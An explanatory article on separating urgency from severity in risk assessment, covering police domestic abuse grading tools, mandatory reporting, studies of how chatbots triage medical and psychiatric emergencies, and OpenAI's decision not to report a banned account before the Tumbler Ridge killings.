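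The checklist is DASH, short for Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Honour-Based Violence. An officer who attends a call asks the victim 27 questions, such as whether the abuse is happening more often and whether the abuser has ever tried to strangle them. The officer then grades the case as standard, medium or high risk. Standard means there is no evidence that serious harm is likely, medium means serious harm is unlikely unless circumstances change, and high means it could happen at any time. Guidance suggests a high grade after 14 yes answers but leaves the decision to the officer. High-risk cases go to a panel of local agencies, which plans how to protect the victim.

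The phrase "at any time" gives no timeframe, though it sounds urgent. It applies both to a man waiting outside the house and to one who may attack next spring.

Forces have applied the grades very differently. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites an inspection in which ten of 28 forces graded fewer than 10% of cases as high risk and three graded more than 80% as high risk.

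### How well the grades predicted violence

Grogger and colleagues followed about 165,000 calls to Greater Manchester Police from 2014 to 2018, all involving heterosexual partners or ex-partners. They checked whether, within a year, the police recorded another incident between the same two people that involved an injury or a sexual offence.

Turner, Medina and Brown (2019), in *Dashing Hopes?*, studied a large urban force that they don't name, using each couple's first recorded incident. Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza (2022), in *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment*, picked one incident per couple at random. Both of these studies looked for a violent or sexual offence at least as serious as an assault with injury. Here are the results for partners and ex-partners:

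| | Manchester | Unnamed force, first incidents | Unnamed force, random incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims harmed again within a year | 11.8% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| Cases graded high | 8.5% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| Sensitivity of the high grade | 11.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.515 | 0.544 | 0.567 |

If officers had assigned the same number of high grades at random, the sensitivity would have matched the share of cases graded high. They did slightly better than chance in the first two columns and slightly worse in the third. In Manchester, violence followed within a year in 15.6% of the high-risk cases and 11.5% of the rest.

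Protection given after a high grade may have prevented some of the violence officers predicted, but this can't explain most of their errors. In the Manchester test sample, officers graded about 1,390 calls as high risk and missed 1,702 others that led to violence. Even if every call graded high risk would have led to violence without protection, officers would have found only 45% of the dangerous cases. *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) develops methods to adjust for this effect and still finds that officers predicted poorly, in some cases worse than chance.

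Part of the problem is that officers get inaccurate information. In the 2019 study, when victims said the abuser had no history with the police, police records contradicted them 52% of the time. Officers also gave a lot of weight to the victim's fear and to whether the abuse was getting worse, but both predicted little about the following year.

Missing answers cause problems too. After one woman's murder, the police watchdog criticised the form's "don't know" option for making officers less likely to get a definite yes, according to The Star's *Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool* (2025). In one of the Manchester models, a missing answer about strangulation predicted more violence than either a yes or a no. An officer who counts only the yes answers would treat that blank as a sign of lower risk.

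These studies do not show whether DASH does better at identifying victims at risk of homicide, because homicide is too rare for them to measure separately. They also miss violence that nobody reported and controlling behaviour that left no injury.

### What police records added

Grogger and colleagues trained random forests, models in which many decision trees vote, on the DASH answers, on two years of call and criminal history, and on both. They set the models to accept about ten false alarms for each missed case. The published error rates imply these results:

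| | Calls flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' high grade | 9% | 11% | 16% |
| Model using DASH answers | 50% | 67% | 16% |
| Model using police history | 45% | 69% | 18% |
| Model using both | 43% | 71% | 19% |

The models found about six times as many dangerous cases as the officers did, mainly because they flagged about five times as many calls. Acting on all those flags would mean giving intensive support to nearly half of all victims, which no panel of agencies could do.

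The 2022 study makes a fairer comparison, because its model flagged the same number of cases as the officers. The model used police records, local statistics and DASH, and identified 19.1% of the victims who later suffered serious harm, compared with the officers' 3.7%. About five in six of its flags were still false alarms. Removing DASH from the model made almost no difference. The strongest predictor was the time since the abuser's last domestic abuse incident, and more recent incidents indicated greater danger.

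### The replacement for DASH

In 2022 the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, launched the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA), which uses more open questions and focuses more on controlling behaviour. Its *Police better equipped to spot controlling behaviour* (2022) reports that in a pilot, the share of officers who reached the same decision as a domestic abuse expert rose by 38%. If that is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 50% to 69% or from 20% to 28%. The figure also measures agreement with an expert, who may be wrong about what will happen next.

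Police forces have been slow to switch from DASH to DARA. Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers ‘snapshot’ of risks* cites a BBC information request that found more than half still using DASH. The Week's *Dash* reports that Jess Phillips, then the safeguarding minister, told the BBC that DASH "doesn't work". SafeLives, the charity that helped to develop DASH, responded in *Risk pathways and our position on DASH* (2025) that the government should update the checklist but not scrap it before a tested alternative exists. It also notes that DARA is only for the police and doesn't cover honour-based abuse.

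*Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025), a statement from the National Police Chiefs' Council, recommends DARA for officers at the scene and adds that the College of Policing doesn't believe predictive models can yet replace the interview. Bahl, Grogger and colleagues, in *Domestic abuse* (2025), want police to build such models into their call-handling systems.

### Danger tonight and danger within a year

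That proposal would use a forecast for the next year to make a decision about the next few minutes. The tools measure different things:

| Tool | What it measures | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Call handler's priority | How soon an officer should arrive | Minutes to hours |
| DASH high grade | Whether serious harm could happen "at any time" | No limit |
| DARA | The risk as an officer judges it at the scene | A snapshot |
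| Models using police history | Whether the police will record another serious offence | A year |

Suppose two women call the police at the same moment. The first woman's partner has a long record of violence and is in custody until Friday. The 2022 model might give her a 16% risk of serious harm within a year, which would put her in roughly the top 2% of cases. Spread evenly over the year, that is about one chance in 2,000 on any day. The second woman has never called before, and her partner is breaking down the door. The model might give her a risk below 4%, as it did for most victims. She needs a police car now, while the first woman needs a safety plan before Friday.

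Grogger and colleagues suggest that when a call arrives, software could look up both people's histories and give the call a low priority if the model predicts no further violence. But the model predicts only later violence, not the attack that prompted the call. The researchers note that a credible threat to the victim would be a good reason to override the ranking, but in an emergency the call handler should ask about that threat first. About a quarter of the repeat violent incidents in Manchester followed a couple's first recorded call, when the police had no recent history of calls about them.

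In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested forecasts of 30, 90 and 180 days, and neither the officers' grades nor a model based on the DASH answers did noticeably better than at a year. They could not have tested a forecast of hours, because their data recorded the date of each incident but not the time. An urgency detector would need to learn from repeat incidents on the same day, but Turner and colleagues kept only one incident per couple per day, and Grogger and colleagues also ignored same-day repeat calls. If a man attacked his partner at eight, left when the police came and returned to attack again at eleven, neither study would have counted the second attack as a repeat.

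Long-term forecasts are still useful for choosing whom to support, because support workers can't help everyone for a year. In *Before the First Charge*, Wells, Fyie and colleagues (2026) found patterns in Calgary men's contact with police years before their first domestic violence charge. That is early enough for prevention, but it doesn't help a call handler decide where to send the next car.

The law in England and Wales provides separately for immediate and longer-term protection from domestic abuse. Police can issue a domestic abuse protection notice themselves, and a court must then hear the application for a longer-lasting order within 48 hours. The Home Office's *Strongest ever protections for domestic abuse victims rolled out* (2026) announced that both would be available across England and Wales from 25 November 2026.

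### A broken wrist, a threat and a sleeping child

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot at ten in the evening: "My ex broke my wrist in March. He just texted that he's coming over. My little boy is asleep upstairs." When the chatbot asks about the text, she says he also wrote "you'll be sorry".

| Part of the chat | Response | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| The broken wrist | Advice about reporting it, and a specialist support worker | Days |
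| The threat | Help to get somewhere safe or call the police | Minutes |
| The child at home | A way to keep him safe too, then a referral to children's services | Minutes, then the next working day |

The broken wrist is the most serious injury in the chat, and a detector of violent content would probably give it the highest score. The most urgent words are "he's coming over", which would be harmless in most conversations. A single label for the whole chat would lose at least one of these time limits. It would be safer to give each part its own time limit and respond first to the part with the shortest.

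A model of repeat violence would take the wrist into account only if she had reported it. It wouldn't use the text message, so her score would be the same at ten in the evening as at noon.

The chatbot still needs to find out how far away he is, whether he has a key and whether he can see her phone. It should probably start with a yes-or-no question about whether it is safe for her to keep writing. If the text came last week and he is now in prison, the threat no longer needs a response within minutes, although the violent content of the chat is the same. Her message doesn't break any rule, and none of the safety categories that Egal and Taskin coded covers her situation.

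### When a child discloses abuse

Many places require certain adults to report suspected child abuse. In California, for example, teachers and doctors must telephone the authorities immediately or as soon as practicable, and send a written report within 36 hours. The same deadlines apply to a bruise from last month and a beating the child expects tonight. The child protection agency judges the urgency afterwards, when it decides whether to visit immediately or within ten days. In England, a social worker should decide within one working day what response a referral needs.

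The content of the disclosure triggers the duty to report, so a report is weak evidence of how soon the child needed help. Software trained on such reports would learn which disclosures the law covers. To learn about urgency, it would need the agency's later decision or, better still, the investigators' findings.

A newer British duty works in a similar way. The Home Office's *Freedom from violence and abuse volume 2* (2025) explains that since November 2025, police have had to notify a child's school when they attend a domestic abuse incident in the child's home. A teacher can look out for the child the next day, whether the incident was a threat or a stabbing, but the notice does not make the child safe overnight.

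Legal categories can also leave out urgent cases. According to the same plan, the law counts abuse as domestic only if both people are 16 or over. A 15-year-old whose boyfriend is waiting outside her house with a knife does not meet this definition, but she is in as much danger as a 16-year-old would be.

Child helplines have more discretion over what to report. Childline, the British helpline, normally keeps what children tell it confidential. It will pass on information if it believes someone's life is in immediate danger, which is a test of urgency. It may also do so if the abuser is someone, such as a teacher, who has access to other children, even if the child who called is safe that evening. A child may be willing to talk only because a report isn't automatic. If software sent every disclosure to the authorities, some children might stop talking before they revealed that they were in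 danger.

### Help that the abuser can see

A false alarm in Copenhagen could waste an ambulance, but an alert about abuse can put the person in more danger even when it is correct. Staff at Cerebral and Sona responded to flags by contacting people directly. If an abuser sees "We're worried about your safety" on his partner's lock screen, he learns that she has told someone. Her emergency contact may be the man she is afraid of, and an alert to a child's parents may reach the parent who is hurting the child.

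Domestic abuse services plan for the risk that an abuser will read a victim's messages. Kent & Medway Domestic Abuse Partnership's *Training, policies and tools* links to a "Cover your tracks" page from its menu of help for victims. A chatbot could ask for a safe time and way to make contact before anyone calls back. Its builders could also test whether each reply would be safe if the abuser read it, which neither sensitivity nor response time measures.

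Victims can have good reasons for not wanting the police involved. *They were victims of domestic abuse. They ended up under arrest* (Norris, 2026) reports that police arrested hundreds of abuse victims for crimes committed under coercion or duress. A victim who plans to leave her partner on Friday may also be in more danger if officers visit on Wednesday and then leave the two of them alone together.

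On average, though, a strong police response seems to help. Amaral, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence or Backlash?*, studied more than 124,000 domestic violence emergency calls in the West Midlands. They compared similar cases that were assigned, roughly by chance, to officers who differed in how readily they made arrests. An arrest reduced further domestic violence calls over the next year by 51%. This is good evidence against the idea that arrests usually provoke more abuse. But somebody had already called the police in these cases, so the study doesn't establish what happens when software contacts them against a victim's wishes.

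Some of the most urgent calls contain no description of danger. In Britain, a person who dials 999 from a mobile phone but can't speak can reach the police by pressing 55 when prompted. Other callers have pretended to order a pizza, and a text classifier would probably score those calls close to zero for danger.

A person disclosing abuse in a chat might stop mid-sentence or suddenly write "never mind, all fine now". The SafeUT model seemed to respond to signs that a conversation had calmed down, which may be reasonable in a suicidal crisis. In an abuse case, however, the abuser may have walked in or taken the phone. A service could agree a code word with the person at the start, while it is still safe to write, and treat a reassuring message without that word as a possible emergency.

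## Tests of how chatbots judge urgency

Someone who asks a chatbot how soon to see a doctor may act on a wrong answer without speaking to anyone else, whereas at Cerebral a specialist checked every flag and in Copenhagen a dispatcher was already on the line. In 2026 two research teams tested how well chatbots judge urgency, using similar four-level scales. One found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, while the other found that 15 general chatbots under-triaged 5.5%.

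### 960 answers from ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and the first independent test began two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They ran all 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether the message included false reassurance or a false alarm, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as poor insurance.

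ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels. Three physicians had set the correct answers, and for half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The main results come from the other half, which had a single correct answer:

| Correct level | Vignettes | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
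| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

The paper's abstract places "the most dangerous failures" in non-urgent cases (35%) and emergencies (48%). Both figures are rates of correct answers, though the wording makes them look like failure rates. Press accounts differ on this, but Pulse, a British publication for doctors, correctly reported that the system identified non-urgent cases only 35% of the time. Misreading the figures matters most for non-urgent cases, where it makes the error rate look like 35% instead of 65%.

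### Two illnesses behind the 52%

The emergency figure rests on two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin). ChatGPT Health assessed two versions of each case under 16 conditions, giving 64 answers. It under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and the ketoacidosis in five of 32, so 33 of the 64 answers were wrong.

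During peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers about these. Across all six illnesses, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. Neither this rate nor the 52% for the original two illnesses is an estimate of how often it would miss a real emergency, since both depend on which illnesses the researchers chose.

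One reviewer made this point after reading the new results, and added that the system had not really faced 960 separate tests if the 16 conditions barely changed its answers. That seems right. The 960 answers are useful for measuring the effect of race or reassurance, but of little use for judging how the system handles the range of emergencies.

Reassuring statements from friends or family had a weaker effect than the abstract suggests. In the borderline cases, the recommendation changed more often when these statements were included, but only 21 of the 40 changes across cases with and without them were towards less urgent care. In the urgent and emergency cases with one correct answer, under-triage was slightly less common with the statements (13.4%) than without them (17.9%), though the difference could be due to chance.

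ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of the asthma case with measurements. It described the raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". The patient's speech reflected their current state, but the raised carbon dioxide was a sign that they could get worse within hours. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the problems came in complicated scenarios with an "element of time".

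### The crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner that links to the 988 Lifeline. In one vignette, a 27-year-old described weeks of suicidal thoughts and mentioned a method. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, and in none when it also contained normal test results.

A reviewer asked whether this would happen in other cases, so the team wrote five more scenarios and also counted banners in another from the original set. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the counts:

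| Scenario | Method named | Banners with test results | Banners without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of suicidal thoughts | Yes | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Sleep-deprived new parent | Yes | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| First suicidal thoughts, under stress | Yes | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Antidepressants not working | No | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Worsening depression | No | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Loss of a job | No | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
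| Suicidal thoughts while drinking | No | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The banner appeared in 25 of 128 answers (20%) when the person named no method and in 16 of 96 (17%) when they named one. Ramaswamy and colleagues call this pattern "paradoxically inverted" because a person who has thought of a method is usually in more danger. But the gap is only three percentage points, and 23 of the 25 banners in the group without a method came from one scenario. The paper's main text lists the drinking case, rather than the new parent, as one with a method. Neither case triggered the banner, so the totals are the same either way.

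The stronger finding is that the banner was unreliable. It never appeared for ten of the 14 vignettes, all of which involved suicidal thoughts. Test results don't explain the failures, since they removed the banner in one scenario and made it more frequent in another.

In the scenario that first revealed the problem, all 32 of ChatGPT Health's answers recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, advice the physicians had accepted as correct. Its judgement of urgency was the same whether or not the banner appeared. The banner may therefore depend on a separate detector, as ChatGPT's moderation scores did in the Raine case. Improving how the model judges urgency wouldn't necessarily fix the banner.

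### The same cases in other formats

Pulse reported that OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continuously updates the model. Two reviewers had also doubted that real patients write like the vignettes. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT Health to answer only from the message and to choose a lettered answer even if it would normally ask a question first. They replied that a fixed format allowed fair comparisons, and that real users would probably give less complete information and get worse results.

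Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested the objection about format. They gave one standard version of each of the 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which wasn't available in their region. The six models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes at very different rates depending on the format:

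| Wording | Answer with a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

Two language models assigned a triage level to each free-text answer. They were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things got worse. For every emergency they counted as under-triaged, they scored the answer at the 24–48 hour level. A typical answer about ketoacidosis was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them.

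The scale has no level for "today", so advice to see someone within six hours scored the same as advice to wait two days. The time-weighted scores for forum posts were designed to capture that difference. Still, Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected a new answer for each format, so the models may also have given somewhat different advice.

Requiring models to answer with a letter can hide failures, but it can also create them. In an earlier experiment with an asthma case that the same team had written, three models chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of trials when they had to give a letter, and in every trial when they could write freely.

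A physician who checked some of the answers also disputed the emergency label for asthma, which accounts for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 missed emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay treating these patients. The dispute is most serious for the version without measurements, which the six models sent to the emergency department in only four of 12 trials with the original prompt. They sent the version with measurements there in all 12 trials. ChatGPT Health sent the version with measurements there in only three of 16, which looks like a real failure regardless of the format.

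OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical sources, did much better on the full set of 960 prompts. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* that it under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, always in versions without measurements, and over-triaged 68.0% of the non-urgent cases.

Newer general models still miss some urgent breathing problems. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in four of 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in eleven.

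### Fifteen chatbots and 28 psychiatric emergencies

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested psychiatric cases, which a blood test can rarely settle. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a danger, such as depression with risk to dependent children. For each, GPT-5.4 wrote one case at each of four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24–48 hours, and immediate assessment. A psychiatrist checked all 112 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into messages of about 560 words.

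The chatbots completed 415 trials with emergencies and under-triaged 23, always by one level. Two models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick, produced 14 of the 23 errors, while seven models made none. The errors were also concentrated in certain kinds of danger. These counts combine the study's list of cases with its audit of the errors:

| Main danger in the emergency | Trials | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
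| Suicide | 89 | 0 |
| Worsening mental state | 105 | 17 (16%) |
| All other dangers | 221 | 6 (3%) |

None of the 15 chatbots missed an emergency in which suicide was the main danger, so a test limited to suicide would have given them all perfect scores for emergencies.

### "No suicidal intent" as a reason to wait

The researchers read the explanation for each of the 23 errors. In 20 of the explanations, the chatbot described serious deterioration, a loss of the ability to stay safe, or some other continuing harm, but it still chose the 24–48 hour level. Often this was because the person had no suicidal intent, wasn't violent, or lacked some other familiar sign of an emergency.

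The most frequently missed case was a person with severe panic disorder who had barely eaten or drunk for five days, had hardly slept and couldn't stay safe without supervision. Seven of the 15 chatbots recommended an assessment within 24–48 hours. In their explanations, they gave more weight to the absence of a suicide plan, psychosis or physical collapse than to the person's inability to meet basic needs. The seven included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the problem wasn't confined to the two weakest models.

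In another case, a depressed single parent could no longer feed or supervise three young children. Qwen3 treated the lack of intent to self-harm as a reason that help could wait a day or two. The children needed food and adult supervision that evening, whether or not their parent was suicidal.

These explanations confuse harm with urgency. Suicidal intent and violence are categories that a safety policy would also name. Their absence is good evidence that a message doesn't belong in those categories, but not about how long someone can go without water. ChatGPT Health made a similar error in its answer about asthma when it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and gave too little weight to the rising carbon dioxide.

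One reason for caution is that a model's written explanation may not reveal what determined its answer. Another is that some errors had other causes. Llama 4 Maverick chose the 24–48 hour level for a man with a knife who had tried to break into a neighbour's home and said he would act when released. This is a very familiar kind of danger, and the model described it as immediate. In another case, two chatbots recommended immediate hospital care but gave the lower label, so their advice was better than their score.

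### Why 52% and 5.5% are hard to compare

The two studies differ at every level of urgency:

| Correct level | ChatGPT Health, correct | 15 chatbots, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 35% | 46% |
| Second | 93% | 20% |
| Within 24–48 hours | 77% | 52% |
| Immediately | 48% | 94% |

The largest gap is at the second level, probably in part because the tests define it differently. In the ChatGPT Health test it meant seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, and in the psychiatric test it meant an assessment within one week. Advice to see someone within 48 hours would be too urgent on either scale, but that mistake is easier to make when the correct answer is one week than when it is several.

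The choice of cases probably matters most at the emergency level. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 28 emergencies, and their instructions required each case to contain facts that clearly justified its level. ChatGPT Health's poor score came mainly from one illness that was still getting worse. On the standard version of all 60 medical vignettes, ChatGPT Health gave 80.0% acceptable answers, close to the 81.8% average of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' six models, so a difference in general ability can't explain much of the gap between 52% and 5.5%.

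Differences between the systems tested may still have affected the results. ChatGPT Health ran on gpt-5-mini, a small model, inside OpenAI's own software, while the psychiatric test used models without the software that consumer products add. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 missed none of the 28 psychiatric emergencies. Nobody has run ChatGPT Health on the psychiatric cases or all 15 chatbots on the medical ones. Doing so would help separate the effect of the system from that of the cases.

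Differences in the prompt seem to matter less within the psychiatric test. When Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the definitions of the levels and asked for one sentence of advice, the chatbots under-triaged only 3.8% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found 50% for free text, but they scored such answers by the main recommendation, whereas Weilnhammer and colleagues scored them by the most urgent action in the advice. "See a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if you can't" could count as under-triage under the first rule and as an emergency recommendation under the second.

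All the psychiatric messages also supplied every relevant fact and ended by asking how urgently the person needed help. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study in which a model's triage was accurate on its own but got much worse when the information came from real people, who left things out or misunderstood its replies. The 5.5% is therefore probably optimistic for ordinary use, although a chatbot that asked good questions could recover some of the missing facts.

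### When clinicians disagree

A detector's score also depends on how reliable the correct answers are. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 50 clinicians rate the psychiatric cases, and each case received five to eight ratings. Two clinicians chose the same level 63.1% of the time, and the kappa was 0.502, well below the 0.731 for Sahar's labels. A chatbot and a clinician agreed 58.2% of the time, only about five points less than two clinicians did.

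Suppose that every case has one favourite level and that all the clinicians who don't choose it choose the same neighbouring level. If a share q choose the favourite, the chance that two clinicians agree is

q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 63.1% when q is about 0.76. A chatbot that always chose the favourite level would then match a single clinician's labels only 76% of the time. The best chatbot in the study, Grok-4, averaged 71.8% across the four levels against labels that GPT-5.4 proposed and one psychiatrist approved. A score of 90% or more against such labels might reflect copying one source's habits more than judging urgency well.

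Clinicians agreed more about routine cases and emergencies than about the two levels between them, so the 5.5% is more reliable than the 19.6% accuracy for cases labeled as needing help within a week. At least 75% of the clinicians agreed on a level for 11 of those 28 cases, and for five of the 11 they chose 24–48 hours. Some of the chatbots' "errors" were therefore what most clinicians would have recommended. But on the six cases that clinicians confirmed as needing help within a week, the chatbots were still right only 28.9% of the time. The chatbots do tend to choose too urgent a level, though the original labels exaggerate this tendency.

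The chatbots did slightly worse on emergencies when scored against the clinicians' labels. They under-triaged 8.1% of the trials in which at least 75% of clinicians had judged the case an emergency.

The kappa of 0.502 may understate how well specialists would agree. Only one of the 50 clinicians was known to be a psychiatrist, most had no specific specialty on record, and they spent about 1.7 minutes on each case. The three physicians who labelled the ChatGPT Health vignettes reached a kappa of 0.90, but all three belonged to the research team and used guidelines that one of them had collected. When a physician on Fraile Navarro and colleagues' team reviewed 15 disputed answers, the level they chose was acceptable under the official labels in only six. Members of a team can agree closely because they apply the same rules, even if other doctors would not accept those rules.

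Tests of urgency would be more informative if they included the spread of clinicians' ratings instead of a single correct level. A chatbot's recommendation of 24–48 hours is defensible if half of the clinicians chose that level and half chose a week, but it is a serious mistake if all of them said "now".

### From recognising a crisis to helping

*DistressBench* tests what a chatbot does for someone in a crisis involving suicide or self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations, each with its own checklist. One item might require the reply to name a suitable crisis service. Clinicians gave each item a weight from 1 to 20, and three language models judged whether the chatbot's final reply met it:

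score = weight of the items met / total weight of the items

The median model met 94.5% of the weighted items on avoiding harmful content and 98.2% of those on not moralising. It met 70.3% of the items on practical resources and only 46.0% of those on de-escalation (calming the situation). The best model for de-escalation reached 74.6%, so current models can do better than the median suggests. Developers may have put more effort into stopping harmful replies, which safety tests have measured for longer.

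In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one item on resources. The most worrying of these failures, in which the chatbot offered no route to human help, were much rarer. The final reply offered no such route in 18% of the conversations with a missed item, and the whole conversation offered none in 5.5%. These are about 6% and 2% of all the conversations in which the model fully recognised the crisis.

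The clinicians' reference answers scored 98.7%, but a language model drafted each one from the finished checklist before a clinician revised it. The score is therefore not an independent measure of human performance, and a counsellor who had never seen the checklist would surely score lower.

*DistressBench* records whether each user is thinking about self-harm, planning it, acting on it or recovering. Its score counts the steps a reply takes, but the model doesn't have to say how soon the person needs them. A chatbot could therefore score well on de-escalation and still put someone in the wrong place in a queue.

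Llama 4 Maverick, which was also included in the psychiatric test, met only 20.2% of the *DistressBench* items on recognising a crisis, yet it correctly classified 22 of 28 psychiatric emergencies. The cases differ, and *DistressBench* may require a reply to acknowledge the distress openly. But in the psychiatric test the model was asked directly how urgent each case was, while the users in *DistressBench* were simply looking for support. A model that can judge urgency when asked may not assess it unprompted.

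### One model for harm and urgency

The psychiatric test is considerable evidence that one general model can judge both urgency and harm. The chatbots' rankings correlated with the intended levels at 0.79 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect, and relabelling their answers raised average accuracy from 51.4% to 68.2% without extra training.

Instructions can also help models judge urgency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked models to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon the patient must be seen before choosing a triage level. GPT-5.3 Instant then gave an acceptable answer for 90.0% of the medical vignettes and GPT-5.4 for 88.3%, the two highest scores in the paper. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gain may be partly luck, but the results suggest that a general model can distinguish severity from urgency when told to.

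Moving a threshold is a less convincing fix for the missed emergencies. Qwen3 put eight emergencies at the 24–48 hour level, along with 23 cases that belonged there. Treating everything at that level as an emergency would catch the eight but send at least 23 other people to hospital unnecessarily. To separate the two groups, the model would have to recognise that a person who can't eat, drink or stay safe has little time left, even if they aren't suicidal. Better instructions or training on such cases might achieve that, but neither study compared the two.

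A service couldn't rely on the models' stated confidence to pick out doubtful cases for a person to check. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots reported high confidence in their answers for all 23 emergencies they missed. In a reply to the reviewers, Ramaswamy reports that ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and that this small difference arose largely because some vignettes were easier than others.

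The tests also leave out most of what happens in a conversation. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let the six models answer patients in free text, 60% of the answers made the next step depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked a question. The researchers want future tests to include scripted replies, so that a model can ask, for example, whether an inhaler helped and then revise its advice. For messages from people in distress, a script could also withhold the time limit at first. The user might say only that they feel awful, and mention a plan for tonight only if the chatbot asks about it. OpenAI's safety summaries might supply that fact, but only if the user had mentioned it in an earlier chat.

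## When OpenAI alerts people outside the company: Tumbler Ridge and Trusted Contact

Even a chatbot that judges urgency correctly can only advise the person writing to it, so OpenAI sometimes alerts someone else. It may alert the police when a user might attack other people, parents when a teenager might be in danger and, since May 2026, a friend or relative whom an adult user has named in advance. In the hardest test of these rules so far, OpenAI banned a user for violent conversations but did not report them, and the user killed eight people eight months later.

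### From a banned account to 38 lawsuits

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers examined it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the rules but didn't contact the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the case in a letter to Canadian ministers.

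On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, injured 27 other people and killed herself. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account.

Sam Altman apologised in April in a letter that Tumbler RidgeLines printed in *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026). He wrote, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

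Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman the same month. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported 30 more lawsuits on 2 September, from students, teachers and a principal who were at the school. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new cases on OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). On 21 September the province and the local school board filed the 38th case, by the count in Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). They want OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a replacement school, among other costs.

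The province's first claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist may have to protect someone a patient threatens. No court has applied that duty to an AI company. In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the families' cases, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) describes a filing, made public on 7 December, in which OpenAI denies having a therapist's "special duty to warn".

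OpenAI admits that it banned the account, didn't report it and missed the second one. The two sides disagree about most of the rest:

| | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers found in June 2025 | No "credible and imminent planning" | A credible threat of gun violence against real people |
| What they recommended | Not stated | Telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police |
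| Who made the decision | Not the head of global affairs, and public relations played no part | The global affairs team overruled the investigators, and Altman approved |
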